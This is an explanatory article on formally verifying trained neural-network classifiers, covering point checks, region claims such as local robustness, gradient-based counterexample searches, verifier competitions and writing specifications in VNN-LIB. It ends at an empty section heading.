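# Verifying a trained classifier: checking one input's label and proving claims about whole regions of inputs

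## The classifier, the label and the two kinds of question

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to prove statements about what a trained neural network computes. Much of it deals with classifiers, which are networks that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list (dog, zebra and so on). The weights stop changing when training ends, so the trained classifier is a mathematical function that always returns the same label for the same input.

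Someone who relies on a classifier may want to know which label it gives to a particular photograph, which they can find out by running the network once. They may also want to know whether it gives the right label to every image that differs only slightly from that photograph. If brightness can vary continuously, there are infinitely many such images, so they can't all be tested. Showing that the classifier labels all of them correctly requires a proof, while a single mislabeled image is enough to show that it doesn't.

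### A trained classifier as a fixed function

The network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. A hidden neuron, which sits between the input and the output, then applies another function to the sum. In verification research, this function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive sum unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative sum with zero (the neuron is "off").

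The output layer has weights and biases but no ReLU, and it produces one score per label (these scores are often called "logits"). *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) defines the classifier's label in the standard way, as the one with the highest score. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the label, and a proof about labels can leave it out.

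The margin of a label is its score minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier chooses that label if the margin is positive and another label if it is negative. A margin of zero means that the label ties with another for the highest score. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* by Albarghouthi (2021) assumes that ties never happen, but a claim to be proved must allow for them.

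A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and two labels, A and B:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)          score A = h1
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)          score B = h2 + 1

margin for A = h1 - h2 - 1
```

The weights of h1 are 1 and 1, those of h2 are 1 and -1, and both biases are zero. The output layer sets score A to h1 and score B to h2 plus a bias of 1. Real classifiers work the same way but are much larger. One of the image classifiers that De Palma and colleagues studied has roughly 230,000 ReLUs. This example network takes only two numbers as input, so every possible input is a point in the plane, and we can draw the set that a claim is about.

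### One input, or every input in a region

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to the input x. The two questions then look like this:

```
point check:     f(x0) = c
region claim:    for every x in X, f(x) = c
```

Here x0 is a single input, c is the required label, and X is a region, meaning a set of inputs described by constraints. Nearly all the difficulty of the subject comes from the few words that differ between the two lines.

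A region claim can also put other conditions on the outputs. Albarghouthi gives an example from a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The region contains every situation in which the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while one's own aircraft is fast. The condition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. Albarghouthi calls the constraints on the inputs the "precondition" and the condition on the outputs the "postcondition", terms from the older practice of proving ordinary programs correct.

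The most common region in the research literature is the epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs within distance epsilon of a chosen input. Distance usually means the largest change in any single coordinate, so each coordinate may move up or down by at most epsilon, independently of the others. In the small network, take (1, 1) as the chosen input. Its epsilon-ball is a square:

```
            x2
             |
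 1 + epsilon |      +-----------+
             |      |           |
           1 |      |     o     |     o = the chosen input (1, 1)
             |      |           |
 1 - epsilon |      +-----------+
             |
             +------|-----|-----|------ x1
                          1
              1 - epsilon   1 + epsilon
```

The square includes its edges and corners. With epsilon = 0.1, for instance, it contains the corner (1.1, 0.9), where both coordinates have moved by the full 0.1, in opposite directions. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the region would be a disc that excludes the corners. For an image with 784 pixels, the same definition gives a box in 784 dimensions, which has an equally short description.

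Local robustness is the claim that every input in an epsilon-ball gets the same label as its centre. That label need not be correct. A classifier that labels a photograph of a dog, and every image near it, as a cat is locally robust there but wrong. Researchers often rule out such cases by writing the true label into the claim. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) does this, so its claim is false if the centre is misclassified. For the small network, the claim is that every point of the square gets the required label, A.

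A counterexample is an input in the region that breaks the output condition. In the square, it would be any point where the margin for A is not positive. A region claim is false exactly when a counterexample exists, so proving the claim is the same as showing that there is none. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that, in practice, verifiers work by searching for a counterexample.

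Both questions can be stated in terms of the margin. A point check needs the sign of the margin at one input. Local robustness, as Kaulen and colleagues write it, depends on the sign of the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If that margin is positive, the classifier assigns the required label everywhere in the ball. In the small network, local robustness means that h1 - h2 - 1 stays above zero across the whole square, and whether it does depends on epsilon.

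### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a region claim and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers give each verifier a network file, a specification file containing the claim, and a time limit. They provide no training data or record of the training. If two training runs ended with identical weights, every region claim would have the same answer for both networks.

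The tool needs the weights themselves. Someone who can only send inputs to a classifier over the internet and see the labels can run any number of point checks, but has no network file to give to a verifier. The claim, however, usually refers only to inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the new version of the standard language for such claims, adopts the design principle that a claim should constrain the mathematical function the network computes, whatever the internal details of the file. An engineer can then re-export the network with different internal names without changing the claim.

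Neither file records what a photograph shows. The person who writes the claim chooses the required label and judges that every input in the region deserves it. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) explicitly assumes that the user picks a region in which a human observer would classify every image alike. This reliance on human judgement is unavoidable at present because, as Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly. If somebody could, there would be little reason to train a network for the job. A verifier can therefore prove particular properties of a classifier, such as local robustness around one image, but it can't prove that the classifier recognises cats correctly.

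A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when the claim is false. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier is a sound one that, given enough time, always answers "holds" or "violated", and answers correctly. In practice, it may not get enough time. De Palma and colleagues observe that users of complete verifiers routinely set time limits on large networks, and a verifier that reaches its limit has to answer "unknown".

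The competition's scoring suggests how much researchers value a correct answer over a quick guess. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool needs fifteen correct answers to make up for one wrong one.

### Testing, accuracy and proof

Testing a classifier means running it on selected inputs and comparing its labels with the expected ones, so a test is a batch of point checks. Accuracy is the share of those checks that come out right, normally on a test set not used in training. It is a good measure of the classifier's average performance on inputs like those in the test set. A region claim depends on the worst input in the region, so it can be false even when test accuracy is perfect.

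The best-known demonstration is in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, learned to read handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training images and misread 1.64% of the test images. The researchers used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change to each training image that would produce a wrong label. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the network's accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, well above that of the deliberate changes, caused no errors.

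The result for random noise is more instructive for planning a test. A tester who sampled noisy copies of the digits would have found nothing wrong, even though every digit had a misclassified image close by. Such images can be too rare for random sampling to find. If they take up one billionth of a region's volume, a million random samples will miss all of them about 99.9% of the time. A standard collection of hard images would not have helped much either. When Szegedy and colleagues fed the same altered digits to a similar network with 200 neurons in each hidden layer, it misclassified only 6.6% of them.

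An adversarial attack, which searches deliberately for bad inputs, is much better than random sampling at finding counterexamples. But attacks are heuristic, as Kaulen and colleagues stress, and can miss counterexamples. A failed attack is evidence for the region claim, perhaps strong evidence if the attack is good, but it doesn't prove the claim.

A digital image has a limited number of brightness levels per pixel, so a region contains finitely many images, but far too many to test them all. If each of 784 pixels may stay as it is or move one level up or down, there are 3 to the power 784 possible images, a number with 375 digits.

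The gap between average and worst case also appears in small networks that don't process images. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella studied a small network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The network outputs a position rather than a label, but the same logic applies. All 141 training examples had positions between -0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the typical prediction error was about 2.4 centimetres, which they considered very satisfactory for this kind of network. Yet using their verifier, they found that some permitted combination of angles pushed the prediction outside the range from -0.55 to 0.55 metres. They could prove that the prediction always stays within 0.575 metres of zero.

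How much this matters depends on the use. cleverhans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a blog post, argued that testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional applications, and that security guarantees need verification because an attacker will choose unusual inputs. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but the robot arm is a fair objection, because one bad prediction could send it somewhere it shouldn't go even though nobody is attacking it.

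### Origins

A survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), treats Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 work as the starting point of the field. Unlike today's verifiers, their tool, NEVER, took the training set as an input and trained the network itself. Interest grew after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. In 2016, Huang and colleagues turned the problem into one of verification by asking whether a single classification decision is safe across a whole region around an image. They divided the region into finitely many steps and searched them exhaustively. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that handles ReLU neurons directly and either proves a claim or returns a counterexample. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.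 Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a family of 45 that engineers had built as an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The annual competition began in 2020, and thirteen tools took part in 2026.

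## Checking the label of a single input

A point check takes one run of the classifier. Researchers call the run a forward pass, because the numbers go from the inputs through the hidden layer to the scores. For the example network at the point (1, 1), the forward pass looks like this:

```
inputs          x1 = 1,  x2 = 1

hidden layer    h1 = ReLU(1 + 1) = ReLU(2) = 2
                h2 = ReLU(1 - 1) = ReLU(0) = 0

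scores          A = h1     = 2
                B = h2 + 1 = 1

label           A, with margin 2 - 1 = 1
```

If the expected label is A, the network passes the check.

### What a run costs

In a fully connected network, every neuron takes in every number from the previous layer. A run takes about one multiplication per weight and a similar number of additions. The example network has eight weights, counting the two zeros in its output layer. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have about 13,000 weights each, according to Ladner and colleagues. A laptop can therefore check one flight situation in well under a thousandth of a second.

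Many image classifiers also have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. A 3 by 3 kernel fits into a 28 by 28 image at 676 positions, so applying its nine weights requires 6,084 multiplications. For these networks, the number of weights is only a lower limit on the number of multiplications. The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights and biases and needs many more multiplications than that, but one run is still quick on ordinary hardware.

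The amount of computation needed to check a label is also predictable. Albarghouthi describes a neural network as a graph of operations without loops, so the program performs the same operations for every input and always finishes. Recurrent networks, which often process text, also finish. Their diagrams contain a loop, but it runs once per word, so the length of the sentence determines the number of repetitions.

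### Reading off the label

Before comparing labels, the tester has to know how the network picks a label from its scores. The collision-avoidance networks choose the action with the lowest score, so a tester who looked for the highest would get the wrong action. Reversing the sign of every score turns such a network into an ordinary classifier, which chooses the label with the highest score.

Ties need a rule too. At (1, 0.5), the example network has h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5, and both scores are 1.5. Common software libraries return whichever tied label comes first in the list, so the answer would be A, but reordering the list would change it to B. It seems wrong to count a tie as a pass. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems for verifiers, requires the margin to be greater than zero, which makes a tie a violation. The same rule works for point checks.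 A margin very close to zero is also suspect, because rounding differs slightly between machines and can change the label.

The margin is worth recording along with the label, but it doesn't measure the distance to the nearest wrongly labelled input. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the example's output layer by 1,000 would raise the margin at (1, 1) from 1 to 1,000. Every input would keep its label, so the nearest input with label B would be as close as before.

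### Where the expected label comes from

A point check settles what the classifier outputs for one input. It takes on trust that the expected label is right.

A point check can be valid even when no fact about the world makes the expected label correct. For SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues generated inputs as random numbers between -1 and 1 and gave each one a random label, 0 or 1. After training, the networks returned the expected label for all 260 ordinary inputs in the collection.

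The expected label for a real image usually comes from a person, who can make mistakes. If the image has been altered, someone must also judge whether the change has turned it into a picture of something else, as they must for a region of inputs. Albarghouthi shows three versions of a handwritten 7: the original, a brighter copy, and a copy with a stray dot in the top left corner. A classifier should label all three as 7. This is hardly controversial for a stray dot, but it becomes less obvious as the changes get larger.

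### Why many checks don't cover a region

Testing every image in a region is infeasible, even when each pixel may change only slightly. Suppose each pixel of a 28 by 28 image may move up or down by at most 8 of its 256 brightness levels, about 3% of the full range. Each pixel then has up to 17 possible values (fewer if it is nearly black or nearly white), so the region contains up to 17^784 images, or about 10^965. Even a limit of one level per pixel allows up to 3^784 images.

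A computer that had checked a billion images per second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10^27 by now. Faster hardware would not make it practical to check a number of images like 10^965.

If a network has few inputs, we can test it on every point of a grid, but this still doesn't cover every possible input. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10 billion points. At 13,000 multiplications per point, a graphics card could run them all in minutes. The inputs between grid points would remain untested, because quantities such as distance and speed vary continuously.

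A network of this kind is continuous, so if the margin is positive at one point, it stays positive for some distance around it. That distance depends on how quickly the margin can fall, which can't be found by running the network at that point alone. It requires analysing the weights, which is verification rather than testing.

### What random sampling gives

Random sampling can support a weaker claim, about how common the wrong labels are. Suppose that a share p of the inputs in a region get the wrong label, and that a tester draws n inputs independently and at random. The chance that none of them is wrong is (1 - p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%:

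```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05

n x ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) = about -3

p = about 3/n        (since ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small)
```

A thousand samples without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%. By the same arithmetic, showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion samples without a failure. Ray and Thakkar (2026) similarly note in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that if a software failure affects one input in ten thousand, a tester may need many thousands of runs to see it once.

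The region claim requires that there be no failures at all, and 3/n never reaches zero. Ray and Thakkar distinguish between asking whether the set of failing inputs is empty, which is the usual question in verification, and asking how much probability it carries. In the example network, we can work out both answers exactly. With epsilon = 0.6, the square around (1, 1) runs from 0.4 to 1.6 in each direction, and label B takes a strip along the bottom:

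```
  x2
 1.6  +------------------------------+
      |                              |
      |              A               |
 1.0  |              o               |
      |                              |
 0.6  |\                             |
 0.5  |  \---------------------------|
      |              B               |
 0.4  +------------------------------+
     0.4            1.0            1.6   x1

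 (not to scale)
```

The strip and the small triangle at its left end have an area of 0.125, and the square has an area of 1.44, so B covers about 8.7% of it. Ten random points all miss B with probability (1 - 0.087)^10, or about 40%. With a smaller epsilon, the strip gets thinner and sampling gets worse:

| Epsilon | Share of the square where A doesn't win | Chance that 10 random points all miss it | Chance that 1,000 random points all miss it |
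|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.7% | 40% | practically 0 |
| 0.51 | 1.0% | 91% | 0.005% |
| 0.501 | 0.1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0 (ties along the bottom edge) | 100% | 100% |

The region claim is false in every row. In the last row, the only counterexamples are ties on the line x2 = 0.5, which has no area, so random sampling would practically never find one.

The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the samples. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor whose inputs are whole numbers. A fault can occur only when the input is 50 or more, and at most 0.6% of inputs are that large, so the monitor is at least 99.4% reliable. If it moved to a site where most inputs were above 50, that figure would no longer apply, even though the program hadn't changed. An attacker who chooses the inputs creates an extreme case of the same problem.

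For some purposes, the failure rate is what matters. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines robustness as the probability that a random small change to an input does not change the label. This differs from claiming that every input in the region gets the right label.

### Searching with gradients

A tester who has the weights can use the gradient of the margin instead of guessing how to change the input. The gradient has one number per input coordinate, which is the rate at which the margin rises as that coordinate increases. A program computes the gradient by working backwards through the network from the scores to the inputs, which takes about as much computation as a forward pass. It can then change the input in the direction that lowers the margin.

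The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Fortified Networks* (2018) describes as a multi-step extension of an earlier attack that took a single step. For an epsilon-ball, it works as follows:

1. Start at the centre of the ball or at a random point inside it.
2. Compute the gradient. Move each coordinate by a fixed amount, down if its entry in the gradient is positive and up if it is negative.
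3. If a coordinate has left the ball, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
4. Run the classifier on the new point. Stop if the margin is zero or negative, and otherwise go back to step 2.

Testers normally repeat the procedure from many random starting points. They often follow the gradient of the error measure used in training instead of the gradient of the margin, but the idea is the same.

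In the example with epsilon = 0.6 and a step of 0.4, the search starts at (1, 1). There, h1 rises with both inputs. The other neuron, h2, receives exactly zero, where ReLU has a sharp bend and no defined gradient, so the software has to pick a value, usually 0. Both entries of the margin's gradient are then 1, and the search lowers both coordinates:

```
start     (1, 1)                                margin  1
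step 1    (0.6, 0.6)                            margin  0.2
step 2    (0.2, 0.2) is outside the square,
          so move back to (0.4, 0.4)            margin -0.2,  label B
```

The search has found a counterexample at (0.4, 0.4) after two steps, and one forward pass at that point proves that the region claim is false.

A small change to the example shows why a failed search proves nothing. Suppose the classifier first rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.2 and then runs the same network. The point (0.4, 0.4) still gets label B. But rounding now removes any tiny change to (1, 1), so every entry of the gradient is zero and the search never leaves its starting point. The gradient is also zero almost everywhere else, so restarting the search from random points would be no better than random sampling.

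Researchers call this gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as a network's gradients not being useful for finding adversarial examples. A designer can cause it deliberately or by accident. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) used a staircase function, which works like the rounding above, to defeat CLEVER, a method for estimating how large a change is needed to fool a network. With the gradients masked, CLEVER's estimate was no longer a safe lower limit on that size.

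One way to detect masking, suggested in *Fortified Networks*, is to run a long search with no limit on how far the input may move. The region then contains every possible image, so a counterexample must exist if the classifier ever gives a different label. If the search still fails, the gradients are poor guides. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on voting, several gradient searches on real image classifiers failed for some images even though every pixel could take any value. It is also a warning sign if attacks with full access to a network's weights succeed much less often than attacks without it, since an attacker with full access could always ignore the weights. Both tests can expose a weak search, but a search that passes them may still miss counterexamples.

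The search can also fail because the counterexamples are hard to reach. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to contain such cases. They trained 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 inputs each, and planted ten counterexamples in every one. They trained each network to give a wrong label at the planted points, but only by a small margin, because a large one made the points easier to find. They also trained it to give the right label on inputs that an attack had recently produced. They attacked each region with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

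Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points lay from correctly labelled inputs in two networks, and the distances were very small. For one network with 25 inputs and epsilon = 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026. If the wrongly labelled region around such a point extended only that far in every direction, it would fill about 10^-82 of the ball. These networks were trained to hide their counterexamples, so the result doesn't show how often a thorough search fails on an ordinary classifier.

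The 2026 competition gives a better idea of that. One of its entries, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples with PGD alone. The table compares the number of false region claims it exposed with the highest number that any single tool exposed, using the results from Ladner and colleagues:

| Networks | Number of inputs | SuperSimple (PGD only) | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
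| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 662 | 662 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 33 | 33 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 35 | 39 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 38 | 47 |
| Networks with hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench, 2026 version) | about 12,000 | 0 | 45 |

On the sentence and image classifiers, PGD found all or nearly all of the known violations, so a failed search there is decent evidence for the region claim. More of the claims could be false, though, since several of the other tools rely on similar searches and may miss the same violations. On the collision-avoidance networks, PGD missed nine violations even though there are only five inputs to vary, so a small number of inputs doesn't guarantee an easy search.

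For this reason, *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) takes a success under attack to mean only that the classifier labels the original input correctly and that nobody has found an adversarial example yet. Another competition entry, SobolBox, goes further and sometimes returns "holds" because its search found no violation. It spreads sample points evenly over the region and refines the most promising ones without using the network's gradients. It found 42 of the 47 violations in the collision-avoidance networks, but only 203 of the 662 in the sentence classifiers. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On a set of 21 claims about image-generating networks, SobolBox got 19 right and two wrong, and the penalties left it with a score of -110.

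## Writing a claim about a region of inputs

When a search finds no counterexample, the region claim remains open. To get a proof, someone has to write the claim in a form that a verifier can read. This takes four steps, shown here for the example network with (1, 1) as the centre and epsilon = 0.4:

```
1. Choose the region             0.6 <= x1 <= 1.4  and  0.6 <= x2 <= 1.4
2. State the output condition    score A > score B
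3. Negate the condition          score A <= score B
4. Write lines 1 and 3 in the verifier's language
```

The verifier searches for a counterexample, a point that satisfies both line 1 and line 3. If none exists, the claim holds.

### Choosing the region

For an image classifier, the usual region is an epsilon-ball around a test image. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing such claims, treats the ball as the simplest way to express the assumption that similar images belong to the same class. Its example uses handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an epsilon of 0.005. It also requires every altered pixel to stay between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the region would include pixel values outside that range, and the verifier could return an image that no scanner can produce.

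Epsilon has to be on the same scale as the numbers that reach the network. Many programs rescale an image before the first layer. If a program subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25, an epsilon of 8/255 (about 0.031) on the original scale becomes about 0.125 at the network's input. Someone who kept 0.031 would get a proof about a region only a quarter as wide in every coordinate.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take physical quantities as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft in feet, two angles in radians and two speeds in feet per second. Without rescaling, an epsilon-ball makes little sense, because 0.1 feet is negligible while 0.1 radians is almost six degrees. For their ten properties of these networks, Katz and colleagues gave each input its own limits, so the region is a box with sides of different lengths.

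There are 45 networks because the engineers trained one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In words, property 3 is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards one's own. The region that Katz and colleagues wrote down for it is this:

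```
distance                             1,500 to 1,800 feet
direction of the other aircraft      within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
its heading relative to one's own    at least 3.10 radians (3.14 is head-on)
own speed                            at least 980 feet per second
other aircraft's speed               at least 960 feet per second
```

This is far narrower than the sentence suggests. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross the whole range of distances in about 0.15 seconds. The angles run from -3.14 to 3.14, so the box also leaves out headings between -3.14 and -3.10, which are just as close to head-on. Anyone relying on a proved claim should read its constraints as well as its description.

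A box can also include unrealistic combinations of values, because it lets each input vary independently. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) includes a claim about a network for adaptive cruise control. The car's own speed can range from 0 to 50, the relative speed of the other car from -50 to 50, and the distance between them from 0 to 150. The box therefore includes a stationary car with the car in front reversing towards it at 50. A counterexample there would disprove the claim but matter little on the road. If the claim holds for the whole box, though, it also holds for every realistic situation inside it.

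Some realistic changes to an image are hard to capture with a box of pixel values. Slanting a digit slightly can turn a black pixel white, so an epsilon-ball large enough to contain the slanted digit would also contain many noisy images. One set of problems that Ladner and colleagues describe avoids this by using a generative model, a network that takes a digit and some numbers describing a slant and outputs an image of the slanted digit. The classifier then labels that image. The verifier treats the two networks as one, and the claim fixes the original digit while the slant numbers vary within a ball. A proof then covers every image that the generative model produces from that ball. If the model draws slants badly, the proof has little bearing on real slanted handwriting.

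Sentences are harder still, since replacing a word isn't a small change to a number. The safeNLP claims concern two small classifiers, one that recognises when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot and one for medical questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the researchers who proposed the claims built each region as follows:

1. They took a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognise.
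2. They produced variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. They used another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every variant into a list of numbers called an embedding. The classifiers take 30 such numbers as input.
4. They took the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings.

The claim is that the classifier gives every point in the box the positive label. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and the variants of one sentence can lie near very few of them, so most of the box is probably far from any sentence the researchers wrote. The box may also exclude a paraphrase that nobody thought of. At least 662 of the 1,080 claims are false, but it's hard to say how worrying this is, because a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers and there may be no sentence with that embedding.

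### Stating the output condition

"The label is A" becomes one inequality per rival label, because A has to outscore each of them. The example network has only one rival, B. A digit classifier that should answer 7 has nine:

```
score 7 > score 0   and   score 7 > score 1   and  ...  and   score 7 > score 9
```

This condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, point out that a self-driving car's vision system can afford to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They propose assigning a distance d(i, j) to each pair of labels and limiting the average distance between the true label i and the network's answer:

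```
sum over all labels j of  d(i, j) x P(j)   <=   limit
```

Here P(j) is the probability the network gives to label j. Suppose the true label is "hamster", with "mouse" at distance 1 from it and "truck" at distance 5. A network that gives 30% to hamster, 60% to mouse and 10% to truck has an average distance of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. One that gives 60% to hamster and 40% to truck has an average of 2. With a limit of 1.5, only the first network passes, even though its top label is wrong and the second network's is right. Because the condition depends on the probabilities, a proof must include softmax, which a proof about labels can leave out.

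A condition can also involve the inputs. Qin and colleagues consider a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum from its current state. Friction makes a real pendulum lose energy, so the predicted state should never have more energy than the current one:

```
energy = m g h + (1/2) m l^2 w^2

energy of predicted state  <=  energy of current state
```

Here m is the mass, g the gravitational acceleration, h the height, l the length and w the angular velocity. Writing this condition does not require knowing the correct next state.

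### Negating the condition

The verifiers in the annual competition read a claim as a description of a counterexample, so the file has to contain the opposite of what its writer hopes is true. The original condition requires all the inequalities to hold, so a counterexample needs only one of them to fail. In the negation, each ">" becomes "<=" and each "and" becomes "or":

```
score 7 <= score 0   or   score 7 <= score 1   or  ...  or   score 7 <= score 9
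```

A tie with a rival satisfies this, so it correctly counts as a violation. In the Vehicle language, the writer states the condition in its positive form. For each digit image, Vehicle reports nine completed queries, one for each rival label.

Leaving the "and" in place by mistake can hide counterexamples. Suppose an image gives label 7 a score of 5, label 1 a score of 6 and every other label a score of 2. The classifier answers 1, so the image is a counterexample. With "and", it no longer counts as one, because label 7 still beats eight of its nine rivals. The verifier could then correctly answer "holds" for the claim in the file even though the claim the writer intended is false.

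Forgetting to negate the claim at all is just as bad. For the square around (1, 1), the verifier would search for a point where A wins, find the centre and return "violated", even though the centre meets the requirement. Suppose instead that someone wants A to win everywhere in the square around (1, 0), again with epsilon = 0.4. B wins at every point in that square, so the verifier would find no point where A wins and would return "holds".

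The ACAS Xu properties need more care, because the lowest score wins and the conditions take several forms. Here are five of them:

| Property | Situation, in words | Requirement | What the verifier looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other aircraft is far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | It scores more than 1,500 |
| 3 | The other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" doesn't have the lowest score | No other score is lower than that of "clear of conflict" |
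| 5 | The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" has the lowest score | At least one other score is as low or lower |
| 7 | The vertical separation is large | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | No other score is lower than that of one of the strong turns |
| 8 | The vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score | One of the other three scores is as low as both of these or lower |

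Property 5 has the familiar form of requiring one advisory, so its negation is an "or" over the four rivals. Property 3 forbids the advisory "clear of conflict", so its negation is an "and" over the other four. A counterexample has to give "clear of conflict" a score at least as low as each of theirs.

### Writing the file

The network usually comes as a file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks, and the claim as a separate file in VNN-LIB. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the example's claim for epsilon = 0.4 looks like this (a complete file also opens with a line giving the version):

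```
(declare-network example
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

; the region
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.4))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.4))

; A does not win
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

Counting starts at zero, so X[0] and X[1] are the inputs x1 and x2, while Y[0] and Y[1] are the scores of A and B. The comparison sign comes before the two things it compares. All the "assert" lines must be true at once, so if there were a third label, both rivals would have to go into a single line:

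```
(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

Two separate lines would join the rivals with "and", which is the mistake described above.

Roy and colleagues define the file's query as "satisfiable" if some input makes every assertion true. Many tools therefore print "sat" when the claim is violated and "unsat" when it holds, which is easy to misread as the reverse.

We can test the file on a case with a known answer. If we change the limits to 0.4 and 1.6, which corresponds to epsilon = 0.6, the counterexample that the gradient search found at (0.4, 0.4) satisfies all five assertions. If a verifier returns "holds" for this version, either the verifier or the file has a fault.

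Version 1.0 could express this claim too. It simply assumed that names beginning with X referred to inputs and names beginning with Y to outputs. But it had no precise grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that developers built tools that accepted incompatible variants of the language. Version 2.0 came out in December 2025, according to Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Its main additions are these:

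- **Several inputs and outputs.** A network can take an image together with data about the image, and return both a label and the position of an object.
- **Hidden layers.** A claim can constrain numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs.
- **Several networks, or several copies of one.** These allow claims that compare two inputs, or a network before and after retraining.
- **Number types.** The word "real" in the example permits the verifier to calculate with exact numbers, even though computers round them when they run the network. Writing "float32" asks about the rounded arithmetic instead.

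Before version 2.0, people who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then analyses a different file from the ones people run. The verifier also can't reuse its results about one copy of a network for another copy.

Other workarounds moved part of the claim into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a network for steering an aircraft on the ground, whose output should stay close to a simple linear function of its input. VNN-LIB didn't allow direct comparisons between outputs and inputs, so the researchers who proposed the problem added a connection that copied the inputs to the output layer. In another case, researchers wanted to check whether a network's plans for a power grid obeyed physical laws that involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB lacked these functions, so they built the formulas into the network. This would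 still be necessary in version 2.0, which offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

The 2026 competition had 30 sets of problems, four available only in version 2.0. Most tools still depend partly on the older version. Ladner and colleagues report that developers fell back on it whenever a file contained something their tool didn't recognise.

### Well-formed claims that are wrong or useless

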